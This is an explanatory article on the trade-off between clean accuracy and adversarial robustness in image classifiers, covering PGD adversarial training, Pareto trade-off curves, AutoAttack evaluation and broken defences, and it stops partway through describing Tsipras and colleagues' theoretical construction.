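# The trade-off between accuracy and adversarial robustness in supervised learning: curves, influence functions and the choice of architecture

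## What is adversarial training, and what does it trade away?

Adversarial training is a method for building classifiers that still give the right answer after someone makes a small, deliberate change to the input. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed classes, such as photographs into cats, ships and trucks. Ordinary neural networks classify unaltered photographs very well, but they misclassify nearly all of them once an attacker has adjusted the pixels, even when a person can hardly see the adjustment. Adversarial training reduces this weakness considerably, but the resulting network usually makes more mistakes on unaltered photographs. Researchers call this the trade-off between accuracy and adversarial robustness.

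Most of the work concerns images, because pixels are easy to alter by measured amounts. The usual attacker knows the network's parameters in full and acts only once training is over. (Tampering with the training data is a separate subject.)

### Ordinary training and adversarial examples

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, builds a supervised learning problem from a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels, a loss function, and a set of candidate functions. For a neural network the candidates share one form and differ only in their parameters θ, often many millions of numbers. The loss ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly the network does on input x when the correct label is y. The common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident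 wrong one. Training seeks the parameters that make the expected loss on unaltered inputs, the clean loss L₀, as small as possible:

$$L_0(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,\ell(\theta;x,y)\,\big]$$

We don't have the whole distribution D, so we average the loss over a training set. Stochastic gradient descent lowers this average by taking a small batch of examples, computing which direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss, and moving each one slightly in that direction.

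Nothing in this average constrains how the network classifies points very close to a training image. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong class, and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make the network assign each image to that class. They succeeded with every network they studied. After changes that are hard to see, a network classified every photograph in one varied set as "ostrich". The researchers called such inputs adversarial examples, and found that networks with different layers or training data also misclassified many of them.

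Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. A faulty camera is therefore unlikely to produce an adversarial example, so someone has to search for one.

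Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation of why such small changes can have a large effect on a network's output. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the sum by εmn. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so shifts that are invisible in any one pixel can add up to a large change in the sum.

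### The attack budget

Robustness is defined relative to a limit on how much an attacker may change an input. If δ is the change, the attack budget ε is the maximum size of δ, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget may change every value by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker with an ℓ2 budget can make small changes to many values or larger changes to a few.

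Most of the measurements come from three image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images, also 32 by 32 pixels, in 100 classes. ImageNet, in its usual benchmark version, has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models under the standard perturbation budgets: 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for both CIFAR datasets, 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for ImageNet, and also 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm for CIFAR-10.

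Computers store each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each number up or down by at most 8. A red value of 128, for example, can end up anywhere from 120 to 136, a shift of at most about 3% of the full range. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by the full 8/255, the change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. This fits Bunzel's description of the ℓ2 test as the weaker threat.

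A norm only approximates whether two images look the same to a person, and at 8/255 the approximation is imperfect. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images (out of 10,000) that their best network misclassified under attack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions. From these answers, the team judged that 727 no longer properly showed the labelled object. Three raters from one laboratory cannot settle the exact number, but probably neither people nor networks can achieve a perfect score at this perturbation size.

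### Training against the worst change

Adversarial training replaces the clean loss with the adversarial loss L_ε, the expected loss when the attacker swaps each input for the worst one within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the objective the form that researchers still use:

$$\min_\theta L_\varepsilon(\theta),\qquad L_\varepsilon(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

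The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the change to each image that most increases the loss while the model's parameters stay fixed. The trainer's task is the outer minimization, which means finding the parameters that give the lowest average loss on these worst-case images.

L_ε is at least as large as the clean loss L₀ for every choice of parameters, because δ = 0 is always within the budget. The two losses generally have different minimisers. Within one architecture, the parameters that minimise L_ε therefore often have a higher clean loss than those that minimise L₀, and they cannot have a lower one.

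Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the usual approach is to approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which increases the loss by descending on its negative. With a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255, PGD processes one training image as follows.

1. Add a random offset between −8 and +8 to every pixel value.
2. Run the network on the altered image, compute the loss, and work backwards through the layers to get the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The parameters stay as they are.
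3. Move every pixel value by 2 in whichever direction raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts, and its size plays no part.
4. Project the result back into the budget: wherever the total offset from the original exceeds 8, cut it back to 8. Clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 255.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until ten moves are complete.

In symbols, each round computes

$$\delta^{t}=\mathrm{proj}\big(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(\theta;x+\delta^{t-1},y)\big)$$

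where α is the step size. Take a pixel value of 128 with a random start at 131. If a higher value keeps raising the loss, it goes to 133, then 135, then 137, which the projection cuts back to 136. Ten moves of 2 cover more than the 16 steps between the two edges of the budget, so any pixel can reach either edge from any start. The trainer then makes an ordinary parameter update on the altered image with its original label. The recipe has aged well: *ExGrad* (2026) still uses ten steps of 2/255 to train on CIFAR.

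Each update in adversarial training treats the altered image as fixed, although the best attack changes with the parameters. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem. Under the theorem, if the loss is smooth, the gradient at the exact inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the adversarial loss. Real networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the theorem does not strictly apply. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

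They also checked whether PGD gets close to the true maximum loss. For each of several images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around the image, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based searches will not find inputs with much higher loss, but it cannot rule out a rare one that gradients do not lead to.

### What the attack steps cost

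Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training because of its inner loop. An ordinary update needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas K steps of PGD need K such pairs, as *FreeLB* (2019) explains. Ten steps plus the update itself therefore take eleven pairs instead of one.

Counting arithmetic operations gives a slightly lower figure. Bartoldson and colleagues measured compute in units of one forward pass. An ordinary update takes about 3 units, because its backward pass takes twice the work of a forward pass. An attack step takes only about 2, because its backward pass needs gradients for the image but not for the parameters. Ten attack steps take 20 units. The update takes another 7 in their setup, because their training objective compares the network's outputs on the clean and the attacked image. The total is 27 units, nine times the compute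 of an ordinary update. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that seven-step adversarial training of one network on CIFAR-10 took about four days on a single GPU.

Taking one large step saves computation, and this method came first. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, and trained on an equal mix of the losses on clean and attacked images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this training reduced the error rate under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the error rate on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. The clean error rate can fall because training minimises the loss on a finite sample, and training on harder inputs can help a network do better on new ones.

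Neither of these encouraging results held under harder conditions. Mądry and colleagues found that with larger budgets, a network can overfit to the narrow set of one-step attacks and have no resistance to PGD. On CIFAR-10, their wide network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly after ordinary training, but only 87.3% after training against PGD.

Fast adversarial training has improved since then, but it is still unreliable. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the strongest fast configuration collapsed in about half of its runs without an added safeguard. With the safeguard, it beat every other fast method in the comparison, but a multi-step method that used several times as much compute scored higher.

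### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the price

Training minimises a loss, but published comparisons mostly use two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each input within the budget.

Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy if the attacker is allowed to leave an image unchanged. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed change, including no change. If a model misclassifies 8 of 100 clean images, its robust accuracy on those 100 is at most 92%. Some evaluations include the clean image explicitly. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports the worst case for each image over several attacks, counting the clean image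 as one of them.

Robust accuracy is defined over every allowed change to the input, but a test can try only some of them, so the measured value is an upper limit on the true one. It drops as the attack improves. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Robust accuracies are comparable only under the same attack, so most researchers now report results against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

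Both percentages also depend on the architecture, the structure a model has before training sets its parameters. Depth is the number of successive layers an input passes through, and width is the number of units or channels in each layer. Two families of network dominate the robustness literature. A WideResNet is a convolutional network, so it slides small filters across the image, and it has shortcuts that carry information past groups of layers. WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers, each ten times as wide as in the basic design. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and uses self-attention in each layer to combine information from all the patches.

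RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, lists the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture with both kinds of training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 92.44% | 67.31% |

Out of 100 test images, the adversarially trained network classifies about 92 correctly without an attack and about 67 under attack. The ordinary network classifies about 95 correctly without an attack and none under attack. The 2.3-point difference in clean accuracy understates the loss from adversarial training, because the robust network also learned from 20 million synthetic images. *ExGrad* reports a clean accuracy of 85.74% for PGD training on a somewhat deeper WideResNet using only the standard training images.

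## How can an architecture's trade-off be drawn as a curve?

A clean accuracy and a robust accuracy describe one trained network. The same architecture could be more accurate or more robust if trained with a different objective, so a fair comparison of two architectures needs all the combinations of accuracy and robustness that each can reach. *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposes drawing these combinations as a curve, defined with losses instead of accuracies because losses are easier to analyse.

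### The curve and its two ends

For a fixed architecture and attack budget ε, every parameter setting θ has a clean loss L₀(θ) and an adversarial loss L_ε(θ). Each setting can be plotted as a point, with clean loss on the horizontal axis and adversarial loss on the vertical axis. Models further left are more accurate, and models further down are more robust. No point lies below the diagonal, since the adversarial loss is never smaller than the clean loss.

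Most settings of an architecture can be ignored because another setting beats them. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) gives the standard definition, in which one setting dominates another if neither of its losses is higher and at least one is lower. The architecture's trade-off curve is its Pareto frontier, the set of points that no other setting dominates. From any point on this curve, one loss can be lowered only by raising the other.

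Deng and colleagues word their definition a little differently, comparing a point only with settings that match one of its two losses exactly. This wording can admit points that should be excluded. If an architecture had just two settings, with losses (1, 1) and (2, 2), the second would satisfy the definition despite being worse on both losses, because the first matches neither of them. The rest of their paper makes clear that they mean the standard definition.

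The curve runs from θ*, the parameter setting with the lowest clean loss, to θ*_ε, the setting with the lowest adversarial loss. Several settings may tie for either minimum. For example, a large network can often reach the same minimal clean loss with many settings, some far easier to attack than others. Deng and colleagues therefore break ties with the other loss, so θ* is the most robust of the most accurate settings and θ*_ε is the most accurate of the most robust ones. Without this rule, an endpoint could lie directly above the frontier or directly to its right.

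They summarise the curve with one number, the cost of robustness:

$$\Delta = L_0(\theta^*_\varepsilon)-L_0(\theta^*)$$

Δ is the horizontal distance between the two ends of the curve. It measures how much an architecture's clean loss rises when its parameters are chosen to be as robust as possible, so it cannot be negative. For small attacks, Deng and colleagues also derive an approximation to Δ that depends on how far the best parameters move.

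### Sweeping the mixing weight

Nobody can try every parameter setting, so Deng and colleagues trace the curve by solving a series of ordinary training problems. They add the two losses with a mixing weight ξ between 0 and 1 and minimise the sum:

$$\min_\theta\ \ \xi L_\varepsilon(\theta)+(1-\xi)L_0(\theta)$$

The mixing weight ξ determines how much clean loss can rise in exchange for lower adversarial loss. A change of parameters lowers the weighted sum if it adds less than ξ/(1−ξ) units of clean loss for each unit of adversarial loss it removes. This limit is one unit at ξ = 0.5 and a third of a unit at ξ = 0.25.

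Every solution with ξ strictly between 0 and 1 lies on the frontier. Deng and colleagues state this without a proof, but the proof is short. Suppose θ minimises the sum and some other setting θ′ dominates it. Then L₀(θ′) ≤ L₀(θ) and L_ε(θ′) ≤ L_ε(θ), and at least one of these inequalities is strict. Both weights, ξ and 1−ξ, are positive. Multiplying each inequality by its weight and adding them up gives

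$$\xi L_\varepsilon(\theta')+(1-\xi)L_0(\theta')<\xi L_\varepsilon(\theta)+(1-\xi)L_0(\theta)$$

so θ was not a minimiser after all. The argument uses nothing about the shape of the losses, so it holds for neural networks as well as for simpler models.

Both weights need to be positive. At ξ = 0 the adversarial loss drops out of the sum, and the optimiser may return any of the settings tied for the lowest clean loss, including one that is needlessly easy to attack. The same happens with the clean loss at ξ = 1. Deng and colleagues therefore use ξ = 0.001 and ξ = 0.999 for the two ends. The tiny weight breaks ties but shifts each end slightly along the curve.

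The shift is probably larger at the accurate end. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and an ordinary network under attack can be confidently wrong on nearly every image. Suppose its adversarial loss is 20 and another setting would reduce it to 5. At ξ = 0.001, that reduction outweighs up to 0.015 of extra clean loss, which is noticeable for a network whose clean loss is close to zero.

Deng and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with five values of ξ (0.001, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.999) and joined the resulting points into a curve. The default architecture was VGG-16, a plain convolutional network with 16 layers. The default budgets were 0.3 in the ℓ2 norm and 0.015 (about 3.8/255) in the ℓ∞ norm, where the usual budget today is more than twice as large, at 8/255. They repeated the sweep for networks of different depth, width and type.

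### Points that no mixing weight can find

Every sweep solution is on the frontier, but some frontier points are not the solution for any ξ. For example, an architecture might have only three possible settings, with (clean, adversarial) losses of (0.10, 2.00), (0.35, 1.30) and (0.50, 0.80). Each successive setting has a higher clean loss and a lower adversarial loss, so none dominates another and all three are on the frontier. Their weighted sums are as follows.

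| Setting | Formula | ξ = 0.20 | ξ = 0.25 | ξ = 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.10, 2.00) | 0.10 + 1.90ξ | 0.480 | 0.575 | 0.670 |
| (0.35, 1.30) | 0.35 + 0.95ξ | 0.540 | 0.5875 | 0.635 |
| (0.50, 0.80) | 0.50 + 0.30ξ | 0.560 | 0.575 | 0.590 |

The middle setting beats the accurate one only if ξ is above 0.263, and it beats the robust one only if ξ is below 0.231, so no value of ξ makes it the best. As ξ rises past 0.25, the best setting changes from the accurate one directly to the robust one.

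On the plot, the straight line from (0.10, 2.00) to (0.50, 0.80) passes through an adversarial loss of 1.25 at a clean loss of 0.35. The middle setting has an adversarial loss of 1.30, so it lies slightly above this line, in a dent in the boundary of the achievable points. Minimising a weighted sum of the two losses amounts to sliding a straight line towards the lower left until it only just touches the set of achievable points, and a straight line cannot touch a point in a dent.

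The frontier has no dents if it is convex, meaning that it never rises above the chord between two of its points. It is convex whenever both losses are convex functions of the parameters. Halfway between two parameter settings, each loss is then at most the average of its values at the two settings, so the halfway setting lies no higher and no further right than the chord's midpoint. Both losses are convex for a linear model with squared error or logistic loss. For any fixed change δ to the input, the loss is convex in θ. The adversarial loss takes the maximum of such functions over δ and then averages over the data, and both operations preserve convexity. When the frontier is convex, a sweep can reach all of it except possibly its ends.

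Martinez and colleagues extend this reasoning to neural networks. They point out that the common losses are convex in a network's outputs, though not in its parameters, and that networks in general can approximate the average of any two networks. This is reasonable if the network can be as large as necessary, but it may not hold for an architecture of fixed size, because averaging the outputs of two networks usually takes a network about twice as wide. A fixed architecture's curve can therefore have dents, which even an exact sweep over ξ would miss.

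Other objectives can find them. One is to minimise the adversarial loss while keeping the clean loss within a limit. With a limit of 0.35, this selects the example's middle setting, because the robust setting exceeds the limit and the accurate one has a higher adversarial loss. Deng and colleagues state a version of this problem, with the clean loss fixed at an exact value, before they turn to the weighted sum as the practical method.

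The Chebyshev objective is another option. It measures how far each loss is above its own lowest achievable value, weights the two distances, and minimises the larger one:

$$\min_\theta\ \max\big\{(1-\xi)\,(L_0(\theta)-L_0^{\min}),\ \ \xi\,(L_\varepsilon(\theta)-L_\varepsilon^{\min})\big\}$$

In the example the lowest values are 0.10 and 0.80. At ξ = 1/3 the accurate setting scores 0.40, the robust setting 0.27 and the middle setting 0.17, so the objective selects the middle setting. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, used this objective to trade accuracy against fairness, where the mathematics is the same. They explain that some weight will recover any point on the frontier, including points in the dents, and that the method takes no more computation than a weighted sum. Because only the larger distance counts, however, the objective may select a setting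 even when another has the same value on one loss and a lower value on the other. They also warn against evenly spaced weights, which tend to bunch points together in some parts of the curve and leave gaps elsewhere. In their own experiments, they spaced the weights roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

### Choosing between two models at random

A defender can also get past a dent without any new training, by keeping two trained models and drawing one at random for each input. Suppose the defender picks model 1 with probability p and model 2 otherwise. The expected clean loss is the weighted average of the two clean losses. An attacker who does not know which model was drawn has to choose a single change δ to use against both, and for any input

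$$\max_\delta\big[p\,\ell_1(\delta)+(1-p)\,\ell_2(\delta)\big]\ \le\ p\max_\delta \ell_1(\delta)+(1-p)\max_\delta \ell_2(\delta)$$

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the losses of the two models on the altered input. The mixture therefore lies on the chord between the two models or below it. In the three-setting example, drawing the robust setting five times in eight gives a clean loss of 0.35 and an adversarial loss of at most 1.25, which beats the middle setting.

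An attacker who sees the draw before acting can tailor the change to the chosen model. The inequality then becomes an equality, and the mixture sits exactly on the chord. The defender therefore doesn't need secrecy to reach the chord, though secrecy may put the mixture below it. The defender does need to prevent interference with the draw. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) explicitly assumes that the draw is independent and out of the attacker's reach. An attacker who can resubmit an image until a favourable model comes up will push the mixture above the chord.

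Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that the error rate under attack is a convex function of the drawing probabilities, for any classifiers and any limit on the attacker. A mixture of two models has a lower error rate under attack than the better model alone only if an attacker can fool either model, but not both with the same change, on a large enough share of inputs. That share must exceed the difference between the two models' error rates under attack.

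An ordinary network paired with a robust one fails this test by a wide margin. The ordinary and the robust WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench are 67 points apart in robust accuracy, while an attacker can fool the robust one on only 33% of images. An even mixture of the two would have a clean accuracy of 93.61% and a robust accuracy between 34% and 50%. Compared with the robust network alone, it would gain about 1.2 points of clean accuracy but lose at least 17 points of robust accuracy, so a chord between distant models is a poor substitute for a real intermediate model.

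*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proposed roughly this kind of defence. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, it chose randomly between two classifiers, using a robust one 90% of the time and one that an attacker could always fool the other 10%. Two teams later broke the defence. The theory explains this failure. Unless several choices tie, the best strategy with two models is always either to use each with equal probability or to use only one of them.

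### What Δ leaves out

Deng and colleagues suggest that an architecture with a small Δ does not suffer a great trade-off. That is true in a narrow sense, but Δ is a poor basis for choosing an architecture, since a weak one can have a small Δ simply because it has little accuracy to lose. For example, a model with ten classes that ignores its input and always gives each class a probability of 10% has a clean loss of ln 10, about 2.30, which an attacker cannot change. Its curve is a single point and its Δ is zero, but the model is useless.

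Δ also doesn't measure the change in robustness, which is plotted on the vertical axis. Clean loss may rise by 0.2 between the ends of two architectures' curves, while one architecture gains far more robustness than the other.

Curves can also cross, in which case no single number can rank the architectures. Suppose one architecture has a straight frontier from (0.10, 2.00) to (0.50, 0.80), with Δ = 0.40, and a second has one from (0.20, 1.20) to (0.40, 1.00), with Δ = 0.20. A user who can tolerate a clean loss of 0.30 should choose the second, which has the smaller Δ, because its adversarial loss at that point is 1.10 instead of 1.40. But a user who needs a clean loss below 0.15, or an adversarial loss below 0.90, has to choose the first. It is therefore sensible to fix a requirement on one loss and compare the architectures on the other.

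### From exact losses to measured accuracies

Everything so far assumed exact minimisers and exact losses. Real comparisons have neither, and they usually report accuracies. Deng and colleagues plot one curve for test loss and another for test accuracy.

Loss and accuracy can rank two models in opposite orders. With two classes, a model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 on each of two images classifies both correctly, with an average cross-entropy of 0.67. A model that gives the correct class 0.99 on one image and 0.40 on the other misclassifies the second, but has a lower average cross-entropy of 0.46. The proof that sweep solutions lie on the frontier applies to the losses in the objective, so those solutions may well be dominated when the axes show accuracy instead.

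A related problem is that an attack that maximises the loss may miss a change that would make the network misclassify the input. Suppose one allowed change gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes, while a second gives the correct class 0.45 and a single rival 0.55. The first has the higher loss, 0.92 against 0.80, but only the second causes a misclassification. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) traces the overestimation of robustness to this mismatch between the loss and the classification error. Its attack targets the error directly and, with a standard optimiser, matched AutoAttack's robustness estimates.

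Researchers often vary a parameter other than ξ. The most common is the penalty weight in TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. TRADES adds a penalty to the clean loss for the largest difference an attacker can cause between the network's outputs on the clean and altered images. Raising the weight puts more emphasis on stable outputs. If training minimised this objective exactly, no change to the network could lower the clean loss without raising the penalty, or lower the penalty without raising the clean loss. But Deng and colleagues' curve uses the adversarial loss instead of the penalty, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it. Researchers also vary the attack budget used in training. A smaller budget than the one used in the test usually gives a model between the two ends of the curve, but that model isn't guaranteed to lie on the frontier either.

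Stochastic gradient descent stops at a good parameter setting but rarely the best one, so a sweep yields points above and to the right of the true curve. Their distance from the curve may vary with ξ, which can create or hide a dent.

Even when points on the frontier are known exactly, the curve between them can vary widely. *ROBBO* (Boffadossi, Leonesio and Fagiano, 2025), which presents a method for estimating frontiers from few samples, states that the unseen part of the curve between two neighbouring frontier points can run anywhere inside the rectangle with those points as opposite corners. For the points (0.10, 2.00) and (0.50, 0.80), the rectangle is 0.40 wide and 1.20 high. A straight line between the points is a guess, and if the frontier has a dent there, the line shows a better trade-off than is achievable.

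Chance also adds error, because training runs that differ only in their random starting point produce different networks, and a test set is a finite sample. Wei and Niethammer repeat their whole sweep over several divisions of the data into training and test sets, pool the results, and then remove the dominated points. This is better than a single run, but picking the best of many noisy measurements tends to favour lucky ones, so the surviving models ought to be tested again on fresh data. Deng and colleagues report no repeat runs for their five-point curves and do not name the attack they used, so small differences between their curves are hard to interpret.

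### AutoAttack

Weak attacks overstate the robust accuracy of some models far more than that of others. This is a serious problem for a trade-off curve, because a model that resists only the attack used to test it will appear to lie beyond the frontier.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to give everyone the same strong test, with no settings to tune. It runs four attacks:

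- **Auto-PGD on cross-entropy** is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. The step starts at twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints the algorithm halves it if progress has stalled, and continues from the best point so far.
- **Targeted Auto-PGD** uses the same search with a different loss, and aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. The loss compares differences between the network's raw class scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect on it.
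- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that carries the image across the boundary into another class, and then checks whether that change fits the budget.
- **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that help. It needs only the network's output scores and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Using several attacks matters because a network can defeat one kind without being robust. If its scores are extremely large, for instance, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, and an attack that follows that gradient makes no progress. This is gradient masking, where gradients fail to point towards adversarial examples that do exist. One network in Croce and Hein's tests had a clean accuracy of 93.52% and still scored 89.48% under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, but targeted Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. On another network,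 FAB found no adversarial examples, leaving accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44% and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models without random components. It lowered the reported robust accuracy of all but one, and by more than 10 points for 13 of them. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the seven with the highest clean accuracy each lost at least 15 points. One of these, with 92.82% clean accuracy, had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, which AutoAttack reduced to 26.93%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Much of the apparent progress in combining high accuracy with robustness was therefore due to weak attacks.

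*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the same four attacks as AutoAttack's components. Some researchers run reduced versions to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images, 40 steps instead of 100, and no FAB, and got scores about half a point above those on the leaderboard. That difference is larger than the gap between many competing models.

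### Defences that passed the standard test

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. A later defence aimed at the trade-off showed why that matters. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) proposed giving every real class a dummy partner, so that a ten-class network has twenty outputs. Training teaches the network to assign clean images to the real class and attacked images to its dummy partner. In use, the system converts a dummy answer back into the corresponding real class. The network no longer has to treat clean and attacked images alike, which was supposed to reduce the tension between accuracy and robustness.

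On CIFAR-10, one version of the defence had 88.81% clean accuracy and 58.61% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, found that much of this robustness depended on the attack's objective. AutoAttack lowers the true class's score relative to its strongest rival. The easiest rival to promote is the true class's dummy partner, but the system translates the dummy back into the correct answer, so the attack fails. An attack that lowers the scores of both the true class and its dummy reduced robust accuracy to 29.52%. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of network fell from 25.20% to 10.55%. AutoAttack missed this weakness because the defence had changed what counts as a successful attack, while AutoAttack's objective stayed fixed.

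Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found a similar gap in a defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network and several noisy resolutions of the image. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 88.9% on clean images, 61.8% under AutoAttack, and about 11% under attacks adapted to its randomness and its rule for combining predictions. These figures come from 100 test images, which is plenty to establish a gap of 50 points. One of the defence's authors discovered that a bug in an earlier version of the evaluation had allowed changes ten times larger than the budget, so Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and verifying them with a separate program.

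AutoAttack seems to measure the robustness of ordinary adversarially trained networks reliably, and the differences it finds between them are unlikely to be wrong by this much. A new mechanism that appears to escape the trade-off needs to be tested with an attack designed for it before its point is added to the plot.

### A sweep with a vision transformer

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) used TRADES to train a series of networks on CIFAR-10 and 50 million synthetic images, changing only the TRADES weight between them. Each network was a ViT-B/2, a mid-sized vision transformer with patches of 2 by 2 pixels, and trained for 2,000 epochs, or rounds of training. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255.

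| TRADES weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Dominated by weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 95.21% | 71.22% | none |
| 3 | 94.35% | 71.31% | none |
| 4 | 94.07% | 71.06% | 2, 3 |
| 5 | 93.39% | 70.98% | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | 93.07% | 70.69% | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

A higher weight is supposed to increase robust accuracy and reduce clean accuracy. Clean accuracy falls at every step, but robust accuracy rises only from weight 2 to weight 3 and declines after that. The networks trained with those two weights are the only ones that no other network beats on both measures, so the five training runs produced only two points of a trade-off curve.

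The evidence for a trade-off is weak even between these two. Going from weight 2 to weight 3 lowers clean accuracy by 0.86 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.09 points. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that is 86 more mistakes without an attack and 9 fewer under attack. If the two networks disagreed on only 500 of the attacked images, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 22. Wu and colleagues give no error bars, and a second run could easily reverse which network is more robust. They chose weight 3 for their later CIFAR-10 experiments because it had the highest robust accuracy, but weight 2 looks like the better choice for almost any user.

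The firmer finding is that raising the weight from 2 to 6 lowers clean accuracy by 2.14 points with no measurable gain in robustness. The reason can't be determined from the sweep. The TRADES penalty differs from robust accuracy, so weighting it more heavily need not raise robust accuracy, and a high weight may also make the network harder to train well. The most accurate network had the lowest weight tested, so a weight of 1 might have extended the curve to higher clean accuracy, presumably with lower robustness at some point.

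Longer training affected the results more than most changes in weight did. After 6,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 reached 94.92% clean and 72.52% robust accuracy. That point dominates the 2,000-epoch networks with weights 3 to 6, and its robust accuracy is 1.3 points higher than the weight-2 network's. The five-point sweep therefore shows the trade-off for ViT-B/2 under one training recipe at 2,000 epochs. The architecture's own frontier lies beyond that curve, but how far is unknown.

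## Why would robustness cost accuracy, and must it?

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on clean images, but this does not show that they must. The cause could be the data itself, the number of training examples, the class of models, or even the definition of robust error. More data or a better architecture can remove some of these causes but not others.

The best-known explanation for the trade-off is that the most accurate classifiers rely on information that an attacker can easily corrupt. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) still cite this explanation in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*.

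### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is a weak clue that follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1:

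$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

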